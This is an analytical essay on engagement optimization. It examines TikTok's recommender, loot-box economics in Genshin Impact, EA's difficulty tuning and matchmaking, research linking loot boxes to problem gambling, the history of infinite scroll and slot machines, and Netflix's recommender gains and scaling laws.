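In January 2026, ByteDance completed the transfer of TikTok's US operations to a joint venture with mostly American owners, keeping a 19.9% stake. The venture told the government that it was "retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm on US user data, according to the Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026). The department relied on a letter from the venture's lawyer and did not describe any independent test. Legis1 reports that ByteDance still owns the algorithm's intellectual property and licenses it to the venture.

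Retraining could change the feed even if the code stays the same. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that a recommender's training data shapes its behavior more than its algorithm does. But the public can't tell what has changed. In a letter that May, Senator Edward Markey (2026) complained that the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards against manipulation of the algorithm. None of the audits covers the retrained system, because Masood and colleagues finished collecting their data before the transfer and the other audits are older.

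### The internal documents in Kentucky's lawsuit

According to Kentucky's 2024 complaint against TikTok, the company calculated that people form a habit after watching 260 videos. The state inferred that an average user could become "addicted" in under 35 minutes.

The state's figure is right only if each video lasts about eight seconds. At 15 seconds each, 260 videos take 65 minutes, and a user might spread them over a week. More importantly, the state wrote "addicted" where the company had written "habit." Product teams often look for the amount of early use that predicts whether people will keep coming back. If TikTok arrived at 260 that way, the people who reach it may mostly be those who liked the app from the start. The number then wouldn't be evidence that watching 260 videos causes a habit, let alone an addiction.

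TikTok tested a prompt meant to help teenagers manage their time, and their average use fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The stricter limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment reduced use by 16%. The small drop fits the European Commission's preliminary finding that TikTok's time-management tools are easy to dismiss. It doesn't prove that teenagers are addicted, because those who were happy with their use would ignore the prompt too.

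TikTok replied that the complaint relies on misleading quotations and takes outdated documents out of context. That may well be true of some passages, since a state suing a company has an incentive to quote the most damaging ones. Publishing the full studies behind both numbers would settle the question.

### Is it the model, the format or the catalog?

The best way to measure the effect of TikTok's recommender would be to show randomly chosen users videos picked at random from the same pool. No outsider can do that, but Kalra's experiment on a TikTok-like Indian platform came close. Showing users random posts reduced viewing by only 14%, so most viewing on that platform evidently didn't depend on personalization.

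TikTok's model probably contributes more than that. Kalra's users viewed about 247 posts a month under the normal ranking, or roughly an hour of fifteen-second videos, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who spend an hour a day on an app. The random posts also resembled an average user's feed, which means ranking had already filtered them. And Meta and Kuaishou, a Chinese rival of ByteDance, have raised engagement by improving their models.

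Autoplay works differently on TikTok than on Netflix. If a viewer does nothing, TikTok normally repeats the same video instead of moving on to another. The viewer still has to swipe, but never has to choose what comes next. The Netflix experiment therefore can't show how much autoplay adds on TikTok.

The catalog matters too, because a recommender can only be as good as the videos available to it. In *American Idle*, Wei argues that TikTok's editing tools make every user more creative by letting them borrow any part of someone else's video. Easy remixing increases the supply of entertainment and widens the recommender's search by giving it more variations to test.

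Rivals soon copied the format. Instagram and Facebook introduced Reels, YouTube introduced Shorts, and Netflix tried a feed of short comedy clips. Masood and colleagues report that short-video services now reach billions of people, so the format can evidently attract an audience without ByteDance's model. But Meta and YouTube already had huge audiences, large catalogs and strong recommenders, so their success doesn't show how well the format would do with a poor model. The number of users also doesn't show whether the copies hold attention as firmly as TikTok does.

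The effects of the format and the model are also hard to separate because each makes the other more effective. Full-screen short videos give the model cleaner and more frequent data, which improves the search even with the same algorithm. A better model makes people more willing to let an app choose for them.

Some of TikTok's appeal comes from its other users rather than its recommender. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study would accept much less money to give up TikTok if other students were leaving too, and the difference was larger than for Instagram. TikTok users seem to care at least as much as Instagram users about what their friends are watching, even if TikTok's feed relies on interests instead of friendships.

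## What has data-driven design found in free-to-play games?

A free-to-play game costs nothing to download and makes its money from what people buy inside it. Developers can tune it for spending as well as playing time. This makes players' losses easier to measure, because regretted time is harder to value than regretted spending.

*Genshin Impact*, a fantasy adventure game released in 2020, had grossed more than $4 billion by early 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025). That is about $33 for each of its more than 120 million downloads. *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*, a similar game that typically costs $60, had sold about 29 million copies by the end of 2022, which would be about $1.7 billion at full price. Genshin players may spend nothing or thousands of dollars, whereas Zelda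 players pay once. The complaint's other claims are allegations, because the game's publisher, HoYoverse, settled without a trial.

Genshin players build teams of heroes, and the most powerful heroes have five stars. Players can get nearly all of these only from loot boxes, whose random contents the buyer sees only after paying. To open a box, a player buys Genesis Crystals with dollars, exchanges them one for one for Primogems, and trades 160 Primogems for a token that opens the box. The $4.99 bundle contains 300 crystals, enough for one box but 20 short of a second. None of the six bundles on sale divides evenly into boxes.

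The game also gives players a few free tokens, which introduce them to opening boxes. It features particular heroes for about three weeks at a time, next to a countdown. Some of these heroes have taken a year or more to return.

### A few players pay most of the money

In one popular game in mainland China, loot boxes brought in more than $500,000 a day. The top 10% of spenders generated most of this revenue, and the top 1% generated 26.3%. The average spender in the top 1% spent about 35 times as much as the average spender in the other 99%. If many players paid nothing, the revenue came from an even smaller share of all players.

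This concentration affects which changes win A/B tests. If a change made the top 1% spend 20% more and everyone else spend 7% less, total revenue would rise slightly. A company that compared revenue would keep the change, even though 99% of its paying customers were buying less. Tests of viewing time can have the same problem, but spending has no limit comparable to the 24 hours in a day.

### What a rare hero costs

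The Department of Justice puts the price of a Genshin loot box at $2 to $3, and the chance that it contains the featured hero at 0.3%. If each box has the same probability p of containing a prize, then:

average boxes needed = 1 ÷ p

At a 0.3% chance per box, a player needs 333 boxes on average to get the hero, which costs $833 at $2.50 each. One player in ten would still not have the hero after 766 boxes, which cost about $1,900.

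Genshin limits this bad luck by guaranteeing some five-star hero within 90 boxes. With a guaranteed prize on box n, the formula becomes:

average boxes needed = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) ÷ p

Each box has a 0.6% chance of containing a five-star hero, and players are guaranteed one within 90 boxes. They therefore need about 70 boxes on average to get one, compared with 167 without the guarantee. Half the time, this hero isn't the featured one, and the player has to open up to 90 more boxes. If the second five-star hero is always the featured one, getting the featured hero takes about 105 boxes on average (1.5 five-star heroes at 70 boxes each).

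| | Average boxes | Average cost | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% chance, no guarantee | 333 | $833 | No limit |
| 0.3% chance, with Genshin's guarantee | 105 | $261 | $450 |

The true average is probably a little lower. HoYoverse gives an overall five-star rate of 1.6% including the guarantee, or one in every 62.5 boxes, so the odds apparently improve before the 90th box. At that rate, the featured hero would cost about $234 on average.

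The guarantee lowers the average cost of a five-star hero, but it also makes stopping harder. If the chance per box stays at 0.6% until the guarantee applies, a new player needs about $174 of boxes on average to get any five-star hero. A player who has already opened 70 boxes without success needs only another $47 on average, less than a third as much. Because the next hero has become cheaper, that player has a reason to continue besides the money already spent.

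The Department of Justice alleges that HoYoverse misled players about these odds. It says the company paid a popular YouTuber more than $100,000 for two promotional videos, one of which was edited to show a fake win. The edited video showed twelve boxes opening in a row, although the game allows at most ten, and the wrong color of shooting star before the prize. It received more than ten million views.

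### Tuning difficulty and opponents

*Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue et al., 2017) describes a system that the publisher Electronic Arts (EA) used to adjust difficulty in several games. Earlier methods typically made a game easier when a player seemed frustrated and harder when the player seemed bored. EA's system models a player's progress as a network of states, with probabilities of moving between them, and adjusts these probabilities to keep the player in the game as long as possible.

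This target can differ from what players want. Suppose a game has ten levels, and players quit for good after 10% of failed attempts.

| Chance of passing on each attempt | Average attempts before finishing or quitting | Players who finish the game |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.5 | 90% |
| 30% | 12.5 | 12% |
| 5% | 10.5 | Almost none |

The 30% setting keeps people playing longest, although 88% of them eventually quit after a failure. Players who enjoy a challenge might still prefer it, but those who want to see the ending presumably wouldn't.

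In EA's live games, the system increased engagement by up to 9% but had a neutral effect on revenue, which suggests that keeping people playing longer doesn't always make them spend more.

*EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) proposes choosing opponents in a similar way. Most games try to match players of equal skill. But in one EA game, 5.1% of players who had just lost three matches in a row stopped playing for at least a week, compared with about 2.7% of those who had lost two and then won one. The figure was 3.7% after three wins and 4.9% after two wins and a loss.

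Suppose a player who has lost two matches faces one who has won two. Their risks of leaving add up to about 7.6% if the first player wins and 8.8% if the second wins. A system that minimizes departures would therefore favor giving the first player an opponent they are likely to beat. The proposed system estimates the combined risk for every possible pair of waiting players, then chooses the set of matches with the lowest total.

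Chen and colleagues report results only from a simulation, which was based on 36.9 million real matches. With 200 to 500 players waiting, their method retained an average of 0.7% more players per round than matching by skill. With 100 waiting, it retained 1.2% fewer, which lowers the overall average gain to about 0.3%. The simulated players also left with exactly the probabilities the system had used to choose their opponents. Real players would be less predictable, so the gain in a live game could well be smaller.

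The researchers calculate that a 0.7% gain would compound to 15% over 20 matches, but they didn't test this. Each round of the simulation started with a fresh sample of players, nearly half of whom stopped playing for at least eight hours after one match.

They also point out that a company could use the same method to maximize spending. Activision, another large publisher, received a patent in 2017 for matchmaking meant to encourage purchases. The patent describes pairing a novice with an expert who uses an item the novice might want to buy. A player who has just bought a weapon could also be placed in a match where it works well, so that the purchase seems worthwhile. Activision said it had not used the system in any game.

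Companies can also personalize offers. Chen and colleagues cite Runge and co-authors, who predicted which players were about to leave a social game and showed how the developer could use the predictions to make promotions more effective.

Players might resent a win if they learned that software had arranged it to keep them from quitting. But among these difficulty and matchmaking systems, only EA's difficulty adjustment has a reported effect on real players, and it didn't raise revenue. This only weakly supports the premise that optimization finds new ways to exploit people. Loot boxes, layered currencies and countdowns look more like the work of designers than of optimization, and slot machines relied on unpredictable rewards long before free-to-play games.

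### Loot boxes and problem gambling

*Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers. Those who spent more on loot boxes tended to have more severe gambling problems. The relationship accounted for 5.4% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23. The figure for other in-game purchases was only 0.4%, so the link seems to involve the random contents of loot boxes, not just spending in games.

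Participants in this kind of research had often known they were volunteering for a study about loot boxes, which could have attracted people with strong experiences of them. *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2019) surveyed 1,172 gamers who didn't know the study's aims and found almost the same result, 5.1%. According to *Beyond loot boxes*, studies have repeatedly found effects above 4%, which some researchers treat as large enough to matter to a clinician.

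The link may be stronger in teenagers. *Adolescents and loot boxes* reports 12% for older adolescents, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. Those who had bought loot boxes in the past month scored more than twice as high for gambling problems as those who hadn't. The paper describes this link as an order of magnitude larger than the one between problem gambling and alcohol dependence, but its own figures (12% and 6%) show that it is only twice as large.

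Even a correlation of 0.35 is too weak to show that a particular big spender has a gambling problem. In *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing*, Etchells, Morgan and Quintana (2022) surveyed 2,728 people who had recently played games with loot boxes. Spending was linked to problem gambling, as in earlier studies, but not to mental well-being. This counts against the idea that heavy buyers are generally miserable, although people can regret what they spent without being unhappy overall.

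The direction of causation is also uncertain. Loot boxes could lead people into gambling, or people who already have gambling problems could find them especially tempting. Problem gamblers could also spend too much on games in general, not just on loot boxes.

*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* tested the third explanation using *Heroes of the Storm*, a game that dropped its loot boxes. Problem gamblers then spent significantly less in the game, and the reduction was larger for those with more severe problems. If they had been overspending in general, they should have switched to the game's other items. However, the result lost statistical significance in one analysis that corrected more strictly for testing several hypotheses. Without that correction, low-risk gamblers also appeared to cut back.

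The experiment can't show whether loot boxes cause gambling problems. But loot boxes could still exploit people who already struggle to control their gambling, if those people spend more than they want to because the contents are random.

### What regulation has achieved

In 2018, Belgium's gambling regulator declared that paid loot boxes broke existing law and threatened to prosecute companies that kept selling them. Xiao's *Breaking Ban* later found loot boxes in 82% of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium. An earlier survey found them in 59% of the equivalent British games.

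The evidence doesn't show that Belgium's ban increased the number of loot boxes. Karhulahti (2022), in *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their "ban"*, cautions that Xiao counted simulated casino games, which earlier surveys hadn't. One of the study's reviewers also noted that when compliant games leave the market, the rest move up the rankings without necessarily gaining players. This alone could raise the share of top games that contain loot boxes.

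Karhulahti thinks it is too early to call the ban ineffective. Finland has required cyclists to wear helmets since 2003 without fining those who don't, and helmet use has since risen from 35% to 60%. He doesn't claim that the law caused the rise, but a rule may change behavior slowly without enforcement.

Xiao and Denoo (2023) explain in *What did players think about Belgium's 'ban' on loot boxes?* that Belgium's regulator lacked the funding to enforce its ban. Xiao records what happened next in *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*. In December 2024, the regulator admitted that the ban had "proved difficult to enforce" and concluded that banning paid random items wasn't desirable, though players still needed some protection. A month later, an Antwerp court ruled in a case against Apple that paid loot boxes were illegal. The court also referred questions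 to the EU's highest court, but the parties settled before it could answer them.

Voluntary rules have worked no better in Britain, where the games industry introduced its own in July 2024. Researchers who checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games found that none of those with loot boxes asked for explicit parental consent before letting under-18s buy the boxes, and only 23.5% disclosed that they contained any.

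In January 2025, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, announced that HoYoverse would pay $20 million, about 0.5% of what Genshin had grossed. Under the proposed order, which needed a judge's approval, the company couldn't sell loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent. It would also have to disclose the odds and let players buy boxes directly with real money, without going through several currencies. The order wouldn't limit how many boxes adults could buy.

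The agency's five commissioners voted unanimously to refer the case. Two supported the claims about children's privacy and misleading odds but dissented on the other three counts, including the claim that HoYoverse misrepresented what prizes were likely to cost.

The European Commission proposed broader rules, the Digital Fairness Act, on November 11, 2026. *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) explains that the act would ban the sale of loot boxes and pay-to-win items (purchases that give players an advantage) to anyone under 18. Games would also have to show what their virtual currencies cost in real money. The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on a final text, and it is unclear how many games would count as aimed at minors. *Digital Fairness Act* (Steininger, 2026) reports a "huge outcry" from the industry because the proposal would heavily regulate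 the core of the free-to-play business.

For adults, the proposal relies more on choice. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that it includes an off switch for addictive features. A leaked draft would also have let all players switch off loot boxes, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *EU's draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026). That could help people who know they overspend and want to stop, but the weak screen-time tools on social media suggest that details will matter, such as how easily a player can turn the boxes back on.

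## Were these techniques found by optimization, designed by people or inherited?

Loot boxes seem to owe more to slot machines than to optimization. If most of what holds people's attention online has similarly old origins, the premise that optimization did the finding is in trouble. Three questions help to establish where a technique came from:

- Did it exist before online platforms began measuring behavior?
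- Did a person propose it?
- Did measured responses select it over alternatives, or sharpen it?

A technique that people proposed and then kept because of test results is a case of selection. For a technique discovered by optimization, the answers would be no, no and yes.

*Click it or Leave it* (2026) traces the rhetoric of clickbait to Renaissance Europe, citing bear-baiting and Shakespeare's exaggerated setups. Almost anything resembles something older if the comparison is loose enough, so in the table below an older form counts only if it held attention in much the same way.

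| Technique | Did it exist before? | Did a person propose it? | Did measured responses select or sharpen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational headlines | Yes, in newspapers by the 1880s | Yes | Yes, with mostly small gains |
| Cliffhangers | Yes, in serialized novels and films | Yes | Little public evidence |
| Variable reward | Yes, in slot machines from the 1890s | Yes, though feeds have it anyway | Yes in gambling, unclear in feeds |
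| Infinite scroll | Not closely | Yes, at least twice | Mixed |
| Autoplay | Yes, on broadcast television | Yes | Probably, since it lengthens viewing |
| Outrage | Yes, in newspapers | Yes in newspapers, not necessarily in feeds | Yes, through ranking |
| Faces on thumbnails | Yes, in front-page photographs | Yes | Yes, in Netflix's tests |
| Loot boxes | Yes, in slot machines and packs of trading cards | Yes | Probably, but little public evidence |

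No technique in the table was both new and found by optimization without a person proposing it. Outrage comes closest to arising without anyone proposing it, and infinite scroll comes closest to being new.

### Newspapers and television

Joseph Pulitzer bought the *New York World* in 1883 and ran crime stories under headlines such as "Was He a Suicide?", which withholds the answer much as Upworthy's headlines did. He said Americans wanted something that would "arouse their indignation". Within two years, the *World* had the highest circulation in New York. Sensational stories weren't the only reason, because Pulitzer also sold eight to twelve pages for two cents, while the city's only other two-cent paper never exceeded four.

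Vendors sold these papers on the street by shouting the headlines, so daily sales presumably gave editors some idea of which front pages attracted buyers. That made the newspaper business a weak optimizer too, with one front page a day and no control group. A technique that platforms inherited may therefore have come from an earlier, slower search. The tabloids of the 1920s faced the same pressure at newsstands, so they designed their front pages around large photographs that would sell copies.

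In the 1890s, most newspapers outside New York didn't adopt Pulitzer's style. Similar changes have spread much more widely online. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) analyzed about 40 million English-language headlines from the past two decades. Headlines grew by about a quarter of a word a year, became more negative, and used more pronouns and question words. In 2000, roughly half of *New York Times* headlines were noun phrases, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers", but that share then fell steeply. The overall trends were similar in outlets of higher and lower journalistic quality. Titles of scientific preprints became more positive, so the growing negativity wasn't a general change in written English.

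Nickl and colleagues describe this as cultural selection, in which a feature that attracts readers can spread even if neither writers nor readers know why it works. Their data fit that account but can't confirm it, because they show only how headlines changed over time. Moving online also removed the space limits that had kept print headlines short. In one study they cite, journalists who rewrote headlines for the web made them longer, although this had no effect on clicks.

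Autoplay has a precedent in broadcast television, where a viewer who does nothing gets the next program. Streaming services at first made people choose each episode, and autoplay restored the old default. But broadcast viewers usually had to wait a week to see how a cliffhanger ended, and Netflix viewers wait five seconds. Cliffhangers and continuous play are both old techniques, but the combination may be more effective than either was on television.

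### Unpredictable rewards

Three-reel slot machines appeared decades before the psychologist B. F. Skinner studied how unpredictable rewards affect animals. According to *Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling*, gambling follows a random-ratio schedule, in which the number of plays needed to win varies around an average. Skinner found that such schedules produce frequent behavior that is hard to suppress.

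Animals and people also tend to persist longer after rewards stop if they had been rewarded only some of the time. This may be partly because it is harder for them to tell that the rewards have stopped. A single failure suggests a change if a lever has always produced a reward. But if the lever rewards plays at random one time in ten, 20 plays in a row will all fail about 12% of the time anyway, so a losing streak is weak evidence that anything has changed.

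There is less evidence that this explains human gambling than the idea's fame suggests. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* cites researchers who call the evidence base sparse. In *Brain Cells in the Avian ‘Prefrontal Cortex’*, pigeons performed a task resembling a slot machine, but they won 45.5% of the time and risked nothing, so playing was always in their interest, which is not true for casino customers.

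Slot machine designers have used these ideas deliberately. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, who interviewed designers and gamblers in Las Vegas, reports in *Digital Gambling* (2005) that replacing the handle with a button can double the rate of play from 300 to 600 games an hour, and that experienced gamblers reach 900. If a $1 game returns 94 cents on average, a player loses $18 an hour at 300 games and $54 at 900. Machines that take bets on many lines at once pay out small amounts often, so players feel they are winning when they are "putting 25 in and winning 15 back", as one designer put it.

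Other tricks depend on software. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* describes reel mapping, which makes some symbols on a digital reel much more likely to appear than others. A mechanical machine with three reels of 22 symbols hits the jackpot about once in 10,000 spins. A digital machine that looks the same can hit it once in 20 million. The software can also make jackpot symbols land just above or below the winning line, so the player seems to have barely missed.

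People applied the same ideas to consumer technology. B. J. Fogg began teaching persuasive technology at Stanford in the 1990s, and Nir Eyal's 2014 book *Hooked* recommended that product teams use variable rewards to build habits in users. It is hard to say how much any particular feed owes to such teaching, because some posts are better than others, so a feed offers variable rewards even if nobody plans them.

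### Who invented infinite scroll?

Infinite scroll was a new technique designed by people. Williams (2012), in *Ideas and Invention (and the story of Bing's Image Search)*, says that he and two other engineers came up with it at Microsoft in 2005, after records of user sessions showed that people searching for images wanted to see many of them. Users stayed on the first page of results for about 75% of web queries but only 43% of image queries. In image search, it took the first eight pages to account for 75% of queries. One person went past page twenty before clicking on a picture of a chocolate cake.

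Aza Raskin and his colleagues at Humanized, a small company, built their own version of infinite scroll in 2006. Raskin wrote in a comment that July that they had learned of Microsoft's version only afterward. In Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, he says he was trying to spare people a choice they didn't care about. He told NPR, in *Why infinite scroll's inventor wants to kill his creation* (2026), that he had been blind to how "incentives eat intentions". He also testified about the feature in New Mexico's case against Meta.

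Keeping users on the site was one of Humanized's original reasons for removing the click to the next page. Matt (2006), in *No more “more” pages?*, quotes the company's Atul Varma, who objected that having to click "gives them the opportunity to leave the site". Humanized evidently understood that it was removing a stopping point, even if nobody there foresaw how social media would use the idea.

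Raskin now says people waste something like half a million lifetimes scrolling every month, though he adds that he doesn't remember the exact number. At 80 years per lifetime, that would be nearly an hour and a half a day for every person alive. That is large enough to cover most of the world's scrolling, so it can't be an estimate of the time infinite scroll adds.

Users haven't always responded well to infinite scroll in tests. In *Continuous experimentation*, McKinley describes an A/B test at Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts and vintage goods. People with infinite scroll saw, clicked on and saved fewer search results. They also bought fewer items through search, although their total purchases didn't fall. The team spent a month looking for bugs that might explain this, then separately tested the assumptions behind the feature. Showing more results per page barely helped, and deliberately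 slowing the search down made no difference to purchases.

Etsy dropped the feature. Someone shopping for a particular item may find a page break more useful than someone passing the time would. McKinley also thinks most teams would struggle to throw away so much finished work. A site may therefore keep a feature that people copied from elsewhere, even if it never won a test.

### Did tuning produce anything nobody set out to make?

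The best-documented case comes from slot machines. Silicon Gaming wanted to make the most entertaining machines it could. One of its employees, Gardner Grout, told Schüll the company hadn't understood at first that people "don't really want to be entertained". Heavy players wanted to be totally absorbed, and the animated bonuses interrupted them. The company shortened the animations and made its video poker machines deal faster to people who played faster.

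Some gamblers disliked winning big because waiting for the payout broke their rhythm. In South Carolina, players loaded a machine with credits and jammed a toothpick into the button so it would keep playing by itself. Some Australian machines have an AutoPlay button that does the same.

Silicon Gaming had not set out to serve people who would rather keep playing than win. At least some of those people regretted their gambling. In Schüll's later book, *Addiction by Design* (2012), a woman named Mollie recalls cashing in her life insurance to gamble. She says that as she learned more about her chances, she became "wiser, but also weaker, less able to stop".

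This evidence comes from interviews, so it can't show how much each change added to play. Designers also listened to players and understood what they wanted, so the search wasn't blind. But casinos did select machines over other games on a large scale, and the machines' share of gambling floor space in Nevada rose from 45% in 1980 to 77% by 2004.

Online examples are stranger but less well documented. In November 2017, the writer James Bridle described large numbers of YouTube videos for small children that combined familiar cartoon characters, nursery rhymes and strings of popular search terms, sometimes with disturbing results. Some looked as if software had assembled them from stock parts. Creators who copied whatever got views could have produced such videos even if nobody wanted them to exist.

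But Bridle couldn't establish how many of the videos were automated, and bots may have inflated the view counts. Toddlers also tend to watch whatever plays next, so a high count isn't evidence that the odd combinations held their attention better than ordinary cartoons. YouTube responded by removing many of the videos, so nobody can tell whether they would have faded if the company had changed only what its recommender optimized for.

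"Sludge" videos, which spread on TikTok in the early 2020s, split the screen between two unrelated clips, such as a scene from *Family Guy* and footage of a mobile game. The usual explanation is that the second clip keeps viewers from getting bored. It may also have helped creators get copied television scenes past copyright filters. The public evidence that sludge is an exploit is mostly examples and view counts. Much better evidence would come from showing randomly chosen people the same scene with and without the game footage, then asking whether they were glad to have watched it.

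Videos of whispering, soap cutting and slime are more convincing as discoveries made by optimization, because few television executives would have commissioned them. But people noticed their appeal before recommenders did much to spread the videos. In the 2000s, users of online forums discussed a pleasant tingling set off by soft sounds, and in 2010 one of them named it ASMR (autonomous sensory meridian response). Many viewers say they use these videos to relax or fall asleep. If so, recommenders helped to serve a taste that older media had mostly ignored, and the genre looks more like a good match for what viewers want than an exploit.

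### Filtering old ideas or rediscovering weaknesses?

The evidence in the table suggests that optimization mostly filters and spreads ideas people already had. This weakens the analogy with adversarial inputs. A search for adversarial images can adjust every pixel and produces patterns no person would have proposed, while Upworthy's tests could only choose among headlines its editors had written.

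A more worrying interpretation is that blind search finds real weaknesses without anyone understanding them. Slot machines worked long before Skinner offered an explanation. Pulitzer appealed to indignation deliberately, but a ranking model can end up promoting it without anyone knowing why it works. These two very different methods reached the same result, which suggests that the weakness lies in the audience.

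Rediscovery shows that a search can find weaknesses in human attention without any understanding of them. It is much weaker evidence that a search can find weaknesses nobody knew about, because the ones that newspapers and casinos found first are probably the easiest to find. If tests on billions of people were good at uncovering new weaknesses, there should be clearer examples by now than a few odd genres of video. But some examples may be hidden in companies' unpublished results, and outsiders may overlook techniques that don't resemble anything familiar.

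Optimization can more plausibly be credited with discovering which person responds to what. Every reader of the *World* got the same front page, but ranking on the Indian platform that Kalra studied adjusted the amount of toxic content to each user's past viewing. No editor could have done that for 200 million people. But the same kind of matching also leads people to videos about clock repair that they are glad to have seen, so finding a match doesn't necessarily mean finding an exploit.

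## Have more capable recommenders extracted more engagement?

If recommenders have become more capable, engagement should have risen, whether they got better at matching content to users or at exploiting users' attention. Netflix has published some of the most direct evidence of how much it rose.

### Ten years of recommenders at Netflix

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated how much people would watch if Netflix went back to older ways of choosing what to show them. They fitted a statistical model to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million American users in early 2025, then used it to simulate the older methods.

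In the model, a user either picks one title each day or watches nothing. Every title has a weight that reflects the user's taste, and recommending a title increases its weight. Watching nothing has a weight of 1. This gives:

chance of watching something = total weight of titles ÷ (1 + total weight of titles)

Suppose Netflix had only two titles, a thriller with a weight of 0.8 and a comedy with a weight of 0.2, and recommending a title tripled its weight. With no recommendation, the user has a 50% chance of watching something. Recommending the comedy raises this to 58%, and recommending the thriller raises it to 72%. A recommender that knows the user prefers thrillers therefore gets more viewing from the same space on the screen.

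Zielnicki and colleagues define engagement as the chance that a user plays anything on a given day. If today's level is 100, their estimates are:

| How Netflix chooses recommendations | Engagement |
|---|---|
| Current system | 100 |
| Matrix factorization, the method of ten years earlier | 96 |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | 88 |
| Titles picked at random | 84 |

Matrix factorization, an early form of personalization, predicts matches by multiplying lists of numbers, much as the two-tower design does. Recommending titles this way instead of by popularity raises engagement by about 9%. Ten more years of work added about 4%.

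Even random recommendations keep 84% of engagement, partly because people can still search for titles and continue shows they have started. The 16% loss is close to the 14% fall in viewing that Kalra measured when an Indian video platform showed people random posts.

These simulated estimates could be too high or too low. The matrix factorization in the comparison is a basic, untuned version, so Netflix's real system ten years earlier may have been better, which would make the decade's progress smaller. The model also assumes that people would trust worse recommendations as much as current ones, and Zielnicki and colleagues think this probably makes their estimates too low.

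They also checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users, each of which saw more titles from a particular category, such as films or unscripted shows. The predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. But the experiment changed recommendations only about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, so it can't confirm what would happen if the company replaced the whole system.

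### Sixty days of improvements

Aridor and colleagues measured recent progress with a holdback experiment on 8.56 million subscribers. It covered every improvement Netflix released over 60 days from February to April 2025. The improvements worked by the usual standards of such tests. The number of plays rose by 0.62%, the number of days with at least one play by 0.21%, and total viewing hours by 0.37%, which is about 27 seconds a day for someone who watches two hours a day.

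Days with a play is close to the measure in the ten-year comparison, where the estimated gain over the decade was 4%. About 19 rounds of improvements at 0.21% each would match that gain (4 ÷ 0.21). At 60 days per round, that would take just over three years, while about 61 rounds fit in a decade. If all 61 had raised engagement by 0.21%, the total gain would have been nearly 14% with compounding, more than three times the estimate.

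Netflix may simply have had two unusually good months, or its progress may have sped up. But there are also reasons to doubt that such gains add up:

- Improvements can overlap. If one change helps people find documentaries they like, a later change with the same purpose has less left to fix.
- The old system may get worse. Netflix's catalog changes constantly, so part of the gap could come from the frozen recommender falling behind. The company would then need some of its improvements just to keep engagement where it was.
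- The measure has a ceiling. Someone who already watches every day can't add another day.

The gains didn't fade during the 60 days, so they probably weren't just a reaction to novelty. The ceiling on days means the 4% could understate the growth in viewing time. If the ratio of growth in hours to growth in days were the same as in the experiment, the decade's gain in hours would be about 7%.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a stronger optimizer, though. Some of the changes gave Netflix's models better architecture or data, but others altered how much each user action, such as a play or a thumbs-up, counted in training, which changed what the models were trained to optimize.

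### Scaling laws for recommenders

Netflix's improvements were a mixture of many small changes. Engineers can isolate one kind of capability by training the same recommender at several sizes, then fitting a formula called a scaling law to the results. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, a paper from Meta, use this one:

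loss = a × Nᵇ × Dᶜ

Loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are, N is the model's size and D is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate. Because b and c are negative, loss falls as the model or its data grows.

If b is −0.05, each doubling of the model's size cuts the loss by 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or a model about a million times larger. Under a power law like this, the company can make steady progress only if it keeps multiplying its spending.

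Chen and colleagues found that the same kind of curve fits a recommender after engineers change it, whether the change helps or hurts. Telling a film recommender each movie's genre made it worse with little training data but better with the full dataset. An engineer who ran one small test would have rejected a useful idea. A curve fitted to several small tests can predict the reversal, and five runs at 10% to 50% of full scale together take about 55% of the computation of one full run. Companies can therefore try more ideas for the same money, which strengthens the search even if the models stay the same size.

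A power law also can't hold forever for a measure of accuracy that has a maximum. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, fitted a version with a ceiling to Netflix data:

accuracy = ceiling − (model size ÷ constant)⁻ᵃ

Their system is a generative recommender, which is built like a language model but predicts which existing title a person will watch next instead of the next word. The researchers scaled the main part of the model from 2 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) to 1 billion. They scored each prediction by the right title's rank in the model's list, with 1 point for first place, a half for second, a third for third and so on.

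The estimated ceilings differed a lot between tasks. For long-term taste, the ceiling was an average score of 0.311, which is low in absolute terms but still left useful room for improvement. For short-term engagement, which depends on what someone has just been doing, it was 0.604, and the largest models had almost reached it. For predicting behavior driven by the time of day or a new release, it was about 1, the maximum possible score.

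Lerman argues that feeds favor quick reactions because those are the easiest to predict. Netflix's models are closest to their limit on short-term engagement and have more room to improve on slower, more lasting tastes. But this limit applies only to enlarging the models with the same data and training objective. A new source of data could raise it.

Fast updates can matter as much as model size for short-term engagement. When Netflix's predictions were a day old, their accuracy in predicting short-term engagement fell by 31%, while their accuracy on long-term taste changed by at most 4% even after two days. This helps explain why ByteDance, TikTok's creator, built a system that updates its models within minutes.

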